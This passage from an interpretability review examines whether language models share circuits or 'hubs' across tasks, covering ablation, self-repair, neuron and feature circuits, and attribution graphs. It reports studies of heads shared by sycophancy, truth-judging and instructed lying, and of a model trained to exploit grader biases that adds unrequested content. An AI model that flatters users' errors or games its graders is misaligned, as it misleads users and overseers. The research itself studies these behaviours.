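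Two tasks that look alike to a person may use different circuits. Finding which operation comes first in 6 + 2 × 5 and finding the main word of a phrase both require working out a nested structure, but the circuit for each task could not do the other. The circuit for finding the first operation also didn't transfer reliably to arithmetic, possibly because these models don't calculate one step at a time as people do.

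Kisako and colleagues also warn against treating low overlap as proof of independence, because some pairs of circuits with few edges in common could still do each other's tasks. One possible explanation is that a few shared edges carry much of the information needed for both tasks. Those edges would be close to a hub, but Kisako and colleagues only suggest that they might exist and did not isolate any. Surplus edges may also be part of the explanation. Llama's circuit for writing out an expression could also solve it fairly well when the circuit's size was fixed at 2.5%, and they suspect that a circuit of that size contains more edges than such an easy task needs.

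### Agreeing with an error and lying on instruction

When a chatbot agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have failed to detect the error, or it may represent the statement as false and agree anyway. Pandey tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing the heads involved in three tasks, in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user suggests an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the judging task, the model says whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls this "factual lying", although the prompt doesn't tell the model to deceive. In the third task, the prompt tells the model to be dishonest and assert a wrong answer.

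Each task has two versions, such as a wrong answer and a right one. Pandey scores a head $h$ by how much its output at the last token differs between them:

$$w_h = \big\lVert W_O^{h}\,(\bar v_h^{+}-\bar v_h^{-})\big\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar v_h^{+}$ and $\bar v_h^{-}$ are the head's average internal outputs on the two versions, and $W_O^{h}$ is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. This write-norm score takes little compute because it needs only ordinary runs of the model. It shows that a head's output changes when the answer is wrong, but not whether any later component uses the change.

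Pandey took the highest-scoring heads for each task, using different trivia questions so that the tasks had no facts in common. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for judging statements, with a median of 67%. In all eight models that Pandey tested against the stricter null, which preserves each layer's share of important heads, the overlap was far above chance. Seven models also did the instructed-lying task, and most of them shared considerably fewer heads with it:

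| Model | Top heads per task | Shared by sycophancy and judging | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 62% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 75% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 72% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34 | 74% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 | 71% | 36% |

A control in Gemma 2 2B makes some of these figures less impressive. When Pandey replaced the judging task with another factual task that still required telling right from wrong, it shared 13 of the 15 heads with sycophancy. When the task did not require telling right from wrong, 5 heads still overlapped. Instructed lying shared 6 heads with sycophancy in the same model, barely more than this control, so the overlap alone is poor evidence that the two share a mechanism for detecting errors.

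Path patching provides better evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, the three tasks share 216 edges, and the effects of these edges on any two tasks had a correlation of at least 0.97. Results were similar in Phi-4. A few very strong edges could produce much of that correlation, but they would have to be the same edges in each task.

The ranking of heads also depends on the score. Pandey re-ranked heads by activation patching in three of the smaller models. The top 15 heads for sycophancy and the top 15 for judging shared 10 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the write-norm score had given an overlap of 21 out of 32. An overlap of 3 is still more than chance would produce.

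### Whether the shared heads write the same thing

A head could rank highly on two tasks while writing unrelated information in each. Pandey tested this by comparing the directions of the two changes in its output. If $\delta_h^{\text{syc}}$ is the difference that the head writes in the sycophancy task and $\delta_h^{\text{judge}}$ the difference in the judging task, the comparison is

$$\cos\theta_h = \frac{\delta_h^{\text{syc}}\cdot\delta_h^{\text{judge}}}{\lVert\delta_h^{\text{syc}}\rVert\,\lVert\delta_h^{\text{judge}}\rVert}$$

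A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. The average over the top 20 heads ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across the six models tested. All 20 heads were above 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B, but each of the other models had at least one head with a negative value. The shared heads therefore tend to write similar information.

Gemma 3 27B shows why overlap needs this check. The heads in its first layer write vectors about 100 times as large as those in other layers, so they dominate the rankings for both tasks. Eight of the top 15 heads overlapped, 70 times the number expected by chance, but the average cosine was only 0.06. Pandey left the model out of the analysis of individual heads.

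In five models, many of the same heads also ranked highly for agreeing with opinions, such as those about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. But the direction for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual errors, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value. Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks changed the models' agreement with opinions only slightly, raising it in one of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B and lowering it in the other.

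The same heads recur across tasks and carry different content in each, but this is not enough to show that they integrate information. In Qwen2.5 72B, Pandey ablated eight MLP blocks from earlier layers one at a time, and seven of the ablations changed what the shared heads wrote. The heads therefore depend on many sources, though this may be true of most heads that late in a model. In Gemma 2 2B, the top shared heads attend to the same punctuation and template words whether the user's answer is right or wrong. The information about correctness must already be present at those positions, so these heads seem to pass on a result that earlier components computed.

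### What happens when the shared heads are removed

Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreeing with wrong answers from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore appear to be necessary to keep the model from agreeing with a mistaken user, but not for detecting false statements. They have some of the highest write-norm scores on both tasks, so a high score doesn't mean that a head is necessary.

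Pandey also compared the shared heads with random heads whose output weights were equally large, to check that the effect did not come from removing big contributions. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing the shared heads moved the model's preference by 3.91 logits, compared with 0.61 for the matched heads. The gap was much smaller in Mistral 7B, where the shifts were 0.45 and 0.31 logits.

Pandey measured sufficiency and necessity separately in three larger models. The sufficiency test ran prompts containing a wrong answer but replaced the shared heads' activations with those from prompts containing the right answer. The necessity test replaced the heads' outputs with averages. Results for random heads are in brackets.

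| Model | Effect restored by patching | Effect lost through ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.4% (1.0%) | 12.9% (0.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.1% (0.7%) | −5.2% (0.1%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.2% (−3.4%) | −20.1% (−3.4%) |

Pandey concludes that the shared heads in the 70-billion-parameter models are sufficient but not uniquely necessary. "Sufficient" is too strong for heads that restore 13% of an effect, although random heads restore almost nothing. Ablating the shared heads failed to show that they are necessary, which Pandey attributes to redundancy. This result is more important for judging shared components.

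### Redundancy and self-repair

Redundancy means that several components do the same work at the same time. Suppose two heads each add 3 points to the right answer's score and the rest of the model subtracts 2, so the right answer leads by 4 points. Ablating either head leaves a lead of 1, and the model still answers correctly. Ablating both leaves the right answer 2 points behind. Patching one head into a run where neither contributes raises the lead from −2 to 1, which corrects the answer. Either head is therefore sufficient to correct the answer, but neither is necessary.

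In self-repair, a backup does little until another component stops working. The backup mover heads in GPT-2 Small are an example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the problem with a small model:

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

Here $u$ is the input, $x$ is an early component's output, which normally equals $u$, and $f$ is what a later component adds. Ablation sets $x$ to zero. There are two simple ways for the result $y$ to stay the same:

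- Erasure: $f=-x$. The later component always cancels the early one, so $y$ is zero with or without ablation.
- Self-repair: $f=0$ when $x=u$, and $f=u$ otherwise. The later component adds nothing until ablation, then supplies exactly what is missing, so $y$ is always $u$.

Ablating the early component has no effect under either erasure or self-repair. Under erasure, the component never influenced the result, while under self-repair it normally produced all of it. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring what the later component adds in the intact model. *The Hydra Effect* reports that both simple models describe real language models surprisingly well.

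Ablation can therefore understate a shared component's role in every task that uses it. Lan and colleagues had to remove around 40 to 80 heads from Llama-2-7B to stop it from reliably continuing simple sequences, and they suspected that backups were compensating for the removed heads.

Researchers can reduce the problem by ablating candidate backups together or by removing the information itself. Pandey removed the information by deleting the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, regardless of which component had written it. In Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the rate of agreement with wrong answers by 27 percentage points, from 3.5%. The direction evidently affects how often the model agrees with wrong answers, but the experiment can't show which heads write it.

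A third option is to report removal and recovery side by side. Li and colleagues, who studied how Pythia-410M responds to different proportions of two symbols, score a set of heads $H$ on both. If $\Delta$ is the normal change in the model's preference between two proportions, and $\Delta^{\text{abl}}(H)$ is the change that remains after ablation, the removal score is

$$\text{shrink}(H) = 1-\frac{|\Delta^{\text{abl}}(H)|}{|\Delta|}$$

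The recovery score measures how closely patching the same heads reproduces $\Delta$. With one ordering of the symbols, a single head scored 0.91 for removal and 0.97 for recovery. With the reverse ordering, even 12 heads reached only 0.66 and 0.76, so other components must have contributed.

Redundancy is a plausible explanation for the results in the Llama models, but it can be offered whenever ablation fails. Redundancy also predicts little or no effect, whereas ablation in Llama 3.3 70B produced a 20% effect in the wrong direction. The explanation would be stronger if someone identified the components that take over after ablation, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 Small.

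### Why similar tasks can't settle the question

Much of the overlap in these comparisons is consistent with the tasks sharing an algorithm. Continuing a sequence of numbers and continuing a sequence of months both require finding the next item, repeating a string includes copying it, and judging whether a statement is true and resisting a mistaken user both require information about what is true.

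Some of the overlap could also come from components that do general processing. Patching between closely matched prompts filters out part of this processing, but a component that converts any number into a usable form, or helps write any yes-or-no answer, responds to the difference between the prompts and can score highly on every task in the comparison. The 5 heads that still overlapped in Gemma 2 2B when the task no longer required telling right from wrong may be components of this kind.

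The indirect-object circuit fails on sequences, and the circuits for arithmetic and grammar overlap little, so upkeep is unlikely to explain all the components that similar tasks share. These checks test whether one task's circuit can perform another task or shares many of its edges. Neither shows how many of the components shared by similar tasks also appear in tasks with no step in common. A hub would have to be one of the components that do, so finding one requires a comparison that includes unrelated tasks.

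## Six unrelated tasks in five language models

Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, several of which have no obvious step in common, and tested how much the circuits overlap and whether ablating one impairs performance on the other tasks. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, covered seven models and treated only whole heads and MLP blocks as parts of a circuit. The October revision covers five models, but it scores components with both EAP-IG and RelP and repeats the experiments on single neurons, with results that change what the component results mean.

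Each task has 1,000 examples. The last column gives the change that turns an original prompt into the altered one used for scoring.

| Task | What the model has to do | Change in the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | Different numbers |
| Boolean logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One edit that flips the answer |
| Indirect object identification | Name the person who receives something | The two names trade places |
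| CopyColors | Read about coloured objects and give the letter of the right colour | Answer options in a new order |
| ARC Easy | Give the letter of the answer to a simple school science question | Answer options in a new order |
| ARC Challenge | Do the same for a question that needs more inference | Answer options in a new order |

Three of the six tasks, CopyColors and the two ARC sets, are similar because they are all multiple-choice. Their altered prompts keep the original question and options, so a component that recalls the relevant science would probably behave much the same in both prompts and get a low score. The ARC circuits may therefore reflect how the models pick a letter more than how they recall science. Addition, Boolean logic and naming the recipient are a better test of whether unrelated tasks share components.

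The five models come from only three families. They are Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3-4B. All five name the right person every time and answer at least 98% of the colour questions correctly. The Gemma models score only 57% and 64% on Boolean logic, where guessing would score about 50%, so their Boolean circuits are less trustworthy.

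### Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks

A task's circuit consists of the components that rank in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts. Li and Subramani measure reuse by dividing the size of this circuit by the number of components in the top 10% on a single prompt. Median reuse under EAP-IG was 88.6%, so mostly the same components matter from one prompt to another within a task.

The components that matter for one task are largely the ones that matter for other tasks. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did, so it would be hard to tell the addition circuit from a science circuit by ablating them.

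Removing too many parts doesn't seem to explain this. The EAP-IG circuits had an average necessity of 0.56. The RelP circuits averaged 0.11, so they were barely more important than the random control sets. The specificity gap under RelP was somewhat larger, at 5.4 points, but nearly all of it came from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points. In Llama and Qwen, the gap stayed between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

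Li and Subramani then ablated the shared core separately from the rest, using stricter circuits that contain only components selected on every prompt. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition.

Addition is probably the exception because its circuit includes more MLP blocks than the others. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ordinary addition circuit contains all 28 blocks, while the other five circuits contain 16 to 21. The part of the addition circuit outside the shared core therefore includes several whole blocks. In the May version, which used a simpler score, ablating the components unique to addition reduced Llama's performance by about 83 points on addition and 18 on the other tasks. Some parts of these circuits are therefore specialised, though they are a minority.

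### How much overlap the composition forces

For Gemma, the overlap is almost no evidence of sharing. MLP blocks make up 93.5% of the circuits in the base model and 98.5% in the instruction-trained one. That composition alone would produce a Jaccard index of about 0.73, as calculated earlier, and the observed values ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and for naming the recipient were identical, each with 21 MLP blocks and one head, but it seems implausible that Gemma uses the same procedure for both tasks.

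The May version compared its overlaps with a chance level of about 5%, calculated as if heads and MLP blocks were interchangeable. However, it included the caveat that circuits made mostly of MLP blocks have to overlap.

Circuit composition explains less of the overlap in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. The addition circuit contains every MLP block, so it shares all the blocks in any other task's circuit, 18.4 on average. It shares 26 components on average, so the other seven or eight are heads. The addition circuit has 29 heads and the others have about 40 each. By a rough estimate from these published counts, random selection would produce fewer than two shared heads. Heads that cluster in the same layers would overlap more by chance, but both sets would have to fit into about a quarter of the layers to share seven or eight.

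The components common to all six tasks are even harder to explain by chance. Llama-3.2-3B has 17 of them: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. If each task's circuit were a random selection of the same number of blocks and heads, about three blocks and almost certainly no heads would appear in all six. EAP-IG is clearly selecting the same components across tasks.

Why it does so is less clear. The May version acknowledged that gradient-based scores may favour components with large activations, whatever the task. RelP and EAP-IG also find different circuits for the same task, with an overlap of only 0.23. For naming the recipient, the top 1% of components under RelP were all heads in every model, while EAP-IG selected mostly MLP blocks wherever its circuit was not empty. Overlap between tasks averaged about 0.38 under RelP and fell almost to zero when a component had to be selected on every prompt,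 so only EAP-IG finds a shared core that holds for every prompt.

The ablations support EAP-IG, since they show that its circuits are much more necessary. However, the Llama addition circuit includes every MLP block, so none is left for a matched control. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) argues more generally that overlap between components is unstable, and that a claim about it has to specify the reported subgraph, the pruning threshold and the level of comparison.

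### The shared core of Llama-3.2-3B

The 14 MLP blocks may be shared infrastructure that does general upkeep, as Li and Subramani suggest for such blocks. Consistent with this, the top 1% of components by EAP-IG score lie mostly in early and middle layers in every model, except those for addition in Gemma, which lie near the end.

Their experiment on how circuits develop supports the same explanation. They extracted circuits from ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The share of components that recurred on at least 95% of a task's prompts was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67%. Most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For most of this training, the model scored near chance on addition, science questions and colours. A model that cannot add has no working addition circuit, so the recurring components were presumably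 doing something more general.

For the three heads, Li and Subramani recorded where each one attends from the last token of a prompt, using 16 prompts per task.

Head 4.10 is an attention-sink head, placing 76% of its attention on the marker that begins every text and only 10% on the body of the prompt. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no relevant information to retrieve still has to place its attention somewhere, usually on the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many such heads seem to contribute little to particular tasks, but that removing the opening marker can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the sink at the first position to a two-block subnetwork that needs no information about the text's meaning.

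A mechanism of that kind would count as upkeep. Head 4.10 may still do something useful at other positions in the prompt, because EAP-IG sums a component's scores over all positions, while the attention patterns come only from the last one.

Head 15.18, by contrast, places 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. In three tasks, much of that attention goes to the tokens that matter most. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in the addition task, 47% to "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and 47% to the names when the model has to identify the recipient. Head 9.21 shows a milder form of this pattern. It divides most of its attention between the opening marker and the body, and in the three multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer letters more than about 90% of heads do.

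Of the 17 components, head 15.18 looks most like a hub. It serves tasks with little in common, and what it reads changes with the task. But its attention pattern doesn't show what it writes or which later components use the result. It could be collecting operands for many kinds of computation, or only marking which tokens are important.

A high score on every task doesn't show that a component plays the same role in each. Mohapatra and Bassett compared how a change of instruction affects the importance of a few fixed sites to the answer and the influence of those sites on one another. The pattern of influence rotated by 30 degrees more than the pattern of importance in Gemma-2-9B and by 12 degrees more in Qwen3-14B, but by less than one degree more in Falcon-H1-7B. The comparison is uneven because one site dominates the importance pattern, so that pattern has little room to rotate. Still,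 a component could be equally important in two tasks while affecting different parts of the model in each, and a circuit defined by importance would look the same for both.

### The same comparison with neurons

Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. When Li and Subramani used single MLP neurons as the parts of a circuit, both main findings reversed. Median reuse within a task fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, and the specificity gap grew from 0.7 points to 29.4.

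| Parts and scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The two scoring methods agree much better on neurons than on whole components. The Jaccard index between neuron circuits for different tasks never exceeded 0.19, except between the two ARC sets, where it ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. Tasks evidently use the same MLP blocks but mostly different neurons inside them. This fits the explanation that a shared block contains several separate mechanisms.

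The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Two prompts from the same task select mostly different neurons, so circuits for different tasks would have little in common even if the tasks used the model in similar ways. The specificity gap is stronger evidence because it shows that a task depends more on its own neurons than on another task's. The gap shrinks as the circuits grow, to 18.1 points under EAP-IG when the cut-off is the top 30%.

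Some neurons recur across tasks. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B has 851 neurons and shares an average of 25 with another task's circuit, compared with about nine expected by chance. But no neuron ranked in the top 10% on every prompt, even within a single task. If a shared core of neurons exists, not every computation visibly uses it.

### Learned features

Neurons may be a poor unit of analysis too, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which a separate project had trained on the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. These features can represent the outputs of attention heads as well as MLP blocks, so they cover more of the model than the neurons do.

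Features behaved much like neurons. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed 28.3% more of the task's original accuracy than ablating another task's circuit did. The difference was 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for whole components. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, but most of that gap came from the addition task. Larger feature dictionaries did not reduce reuse much on the three tasks tested, so splitting concepts into narrower features is unlikely to explain the low reuse.

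The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, with 226 parts on average instead of 2,242. But the neuron cut-off takes 10% of all 239,616 neurons, whereas the feature cut-off takes 10% of only the features that receive a score on a given prompt (about 10,700 to 31,100). The difference in size therefore doesn't show that features describe the computation more economically. Nor does it contradict Arora, Wu and colleagues, who report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

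The name task shows that recurrence can be a misleading guide to a feature's importance. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features were in the top 10% on at least half the prompts, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence's template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt.

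The autoencoders also left part of the stream unexplained, ranging from 6% of the variation after the first layer to 53% in layer 22 on these prompts. The experiments kept this part intact, so they would have missed any hub in it.

### Larger models and more tasks

None of the five models has more than 4 billion parameters, and Li and Subramani point out that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable within a task and distinct between tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, ranked by gradient-based estimates of the effect of patching.

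Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their neurons, by the Jaccard index, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Ablating the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Ablating language neurons changed accuracy in other domains by less than 0.5%.

The four domains use largely separate neurons, but these lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, so an analysis of whole MLP blocks would probably have reported heavy sharing. Han and colleagues attribute this arrangement to the need to keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another when a text requires several at once.

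The separation isn't complete. The Jaccard index between domains is 3.0%, some 60 times the roughly 0.05% expected for random sets of that size, although neurons being concentrated in the same layers would account for part of that. Removing the neurons that domains share seems to have little effect. But Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt and didn't score attention heads, so a hub that gathers information earlier in the text, or that consists of heads, would not appear in these figures.

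More of the sharing may occur in attention heads. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, ranked neurons without gradients, by how consistently they contribute to their own layer's output. Across three domains, the top MLP neurons had 8.5% in common, while the corresponding units in the attention layers had 26.4%. Comparisons of whole components show the opposite pattern, with MLP blocks making up most of the shared core.

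### From a shared core to a hub

Unrelated tasks use the same components in Llama, at least under EAP-IG, and removing those components damages most tasks. These results don't show that the components are a hub where the model brings information together, since components that only do upkeep would give the same results.

The core's makeup makes the conclusion even less likely. Fourteen of the 17 shared components in Llama are MLP blocks, which get information from other positions only through attention heads, and only three heads are common to all six tasks.

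The neuron results still don't rule out a hub, because a hub could well involve different neurons in the same block as its content varies. To distinguish a hub from separate mechanisms, an experimenter would have to show that the block performs the same operation on different inputs, and neither overlap nor ablation can show this.

The six tasks were also unlikely to make much use of a hub. Each requires one short answer and doesn't involve working through several stages. A core like Shanahan's would matter most when a model combines processes in new ways, but a model may already have an established way to do familiar tasks such as adding 47 and 63.

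Li and Subramani interpret the overlap more favourably, as a strength of the model and not a failure of the method. Training may produce a small set of general operations, such as the copying done by induction heads, that a model can apply to tasks it has never seen. Learning from examples in the prompt would be hard to explain if each new task needed its own components. On this reading, the shared core is worth studying for its own sake. De Varda and colleagues found that models do better on sums written in words when they reuse more of their digit circuit, which fits this idea but concerns two versions of the same task. Nobody has yet identified a general operation that the shared MLP blocks perform for addition and Boolean logic.

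### Editing a model by component

Whatever the shared blocks do, their importance to so many tasks makes it hard to change one behaviour without affecting others. Some model editing methods alter a weight matrix in an MLP block to change a single stored fact. If that block also matters for arithmetic and for reading names, the edit may have much wider effects than intended. Li and Subramani link this to earlier evidence that edits often have unintended effects, and that finding where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. Their ablations remove whole blocks, which is far cruder than a typical edit, so the results show which blocks are risky to edit but not how large the risk is. The results apply less directly to steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations and leaves every component in place.

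Working with neurons reduces the side effects but doesn't eliminate them. In Gemma 2 2B, addition lost all of its accuracy when its own neuron circuit was ablated, and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 55% to 72% of theirs. Ablating another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26% to 31%. Han and colleagues saw much less spillover, but they removed about a tenth as large a share of the neurons and used far larger models. Smaller sets are safer, but reuse can be as low as 3.9%, so a set of neurons that controls a behaviour on one prompt may have little effect on the next.

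## Hubs in attribution graphs

Li and Subramani's circuits show which components matter for a task but not how those components connect. An attribution graph shows which features feed into which others, but each graph covers only one prompt.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic. They first train a transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP blocks. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

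$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, so only a small fraction of the features are active on any token. The per-layer transcoder, whose features each write to only one layer, is an alternative that takes less compute.

The transcoder is an imperfect substitute for the MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped it into an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of their test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scale at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt,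 and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the rate at which the target's input changes with it. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input before the threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace their contribution any further back.

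Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1, and add up the influence along all paths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Edges only run forward through the model, so the graph has no cycles (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026) and the sum has finitely many terms. Pruning then removes nodes and edges with little influence on the output. With the default settings, it typically removes about 90% of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

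The method could miss a hub inside the error terms. The usual check is the replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes only through features. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. Newer designs have brought modest gains. For example, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.04 from selecting the top features across all layers at once.

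The other is a hub that works by steering attention, as the inhibition heads in GPT-2 do. Attribution graphs hide these effects because they freeze the attention patterns, as RelP does. For example, when a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the induction step that found it. The research group OpenMOSS developed a version for Qwen3-1.7B that adds attention nodes, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, now supports it.

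### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They grouped features with similar roles by hand and found these main paths:

1. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
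2. "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin".
4. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features also raise that score directly, without going through "say Austin".

Interventions in the real model agreed with the graph. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento". In a 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same intermediate step through Texas in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

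The paths meet at "say Austin", which combines information about the place with information about the kind of answer. This makes it a hub for this prompt in a modest sense, though it mainly feeds the answer and doesn't distribute information widely. In the Oakland graph, a different feature, "say Sacramento", occupies the same position.

Shanahan's two definitions of a hub correspond to standard measures of a network. A node's degree is its number of connections, which splits into in-degree (connections coming in) and out-degree (connections going out). Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

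$$C_B(v) = \sum_{s \ne v \ne t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$.

Neither betweenness nor influence reliably identifies the meeting point. If every edge counts as one step, the shortest path from "Texas" to the answer is the direct edge, so this pair adds nothing to the betweenness of "say Austin". For influence, suppose (with invented percentages) that "say Austin" gets 60% of its input from "Texas", and that the answer gets 50% of its input from "say Austin" and 20% directly from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as that of "say Austin".

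Grouping features can also raise a node's degree, because the group has all its members' connections. A researcher who merges ten features into one node may create a hub even if none of the ten is a hub on its own.

### Features that recur across prompts

A hub for the whole model would have to be central in the graphs of many different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues compared graphs for prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. So even when the question stays the same, a feature can be active in all three languages but influential in only some of them.

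The transcoder can also hide recurrence. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. If the model has one general mechanism for producing the word, the transcoder has split it into several features, and a search for recurring features would miss it.

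Some features recur in unexpected contexts. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended, and in academic citations, where the volume number and the journal's founding date determine the year of publication. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

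Addition features can also have more than one effect. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", but they also feed a path that uses 9 as an intermediate value. Features that recognise the type of expression help determine which effect dominates. The addition features therefore broadcast a result on a small scale, but that result is always a sum. All the texts that use these features need the same addition, so a shared algorithm explains the reuse.

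Another feature recurs simply because the prompts are in chat format. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in the systems that grade its answers. The feature represents those biases, and it was active on all 100 short chats they tried but on only one of the same 100 messages without the chat format. Suppressing it and several related features cut how often the model added unrequested verses about a poem it had just written from about 48% to 12%. It also cut how often the model ended answers about law schools with advice to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%.

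These features recur and affect unrelated behaviours, so they would do well on two of the tests for a hub. However, they get most of their input from features that detect a chat between a human and an assistant. They send much the same signal in every conversation, and there is little sign that they integrate information.

### Combining graphs from many prompts

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" of single computations. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds numbers in general. For future work, they suggest merging the graphs of many prompts.

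Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used a similar method to study AI agents that store facts between conversations. These agents perform three operations, each with its own prompt. *Write* extracts a fact from a conversation, *Manage* decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a memory, and *Read* answers a question from the stored facts. Mao and colleagues traced 200 graphs per operation in each of six models and counted which features recurred.

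In Qwen-3 8B, a cluster of about ten features around layer 34 recurred in both Write and Read. It appeared in 45 of 60 held-out Write graphs, where it was linked to 96 different types of content word. In Read, ablating the cluster lowered the probability of the answer about 47 times as much as ablating a random feature from the same layer. The cluster's most frequent feature never appeared in the Manage circuit.

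The circuits had little else in common. Write and Read shared six of their top 30 features (a Jaccard index of 0.111), and Write and Manage shared three.

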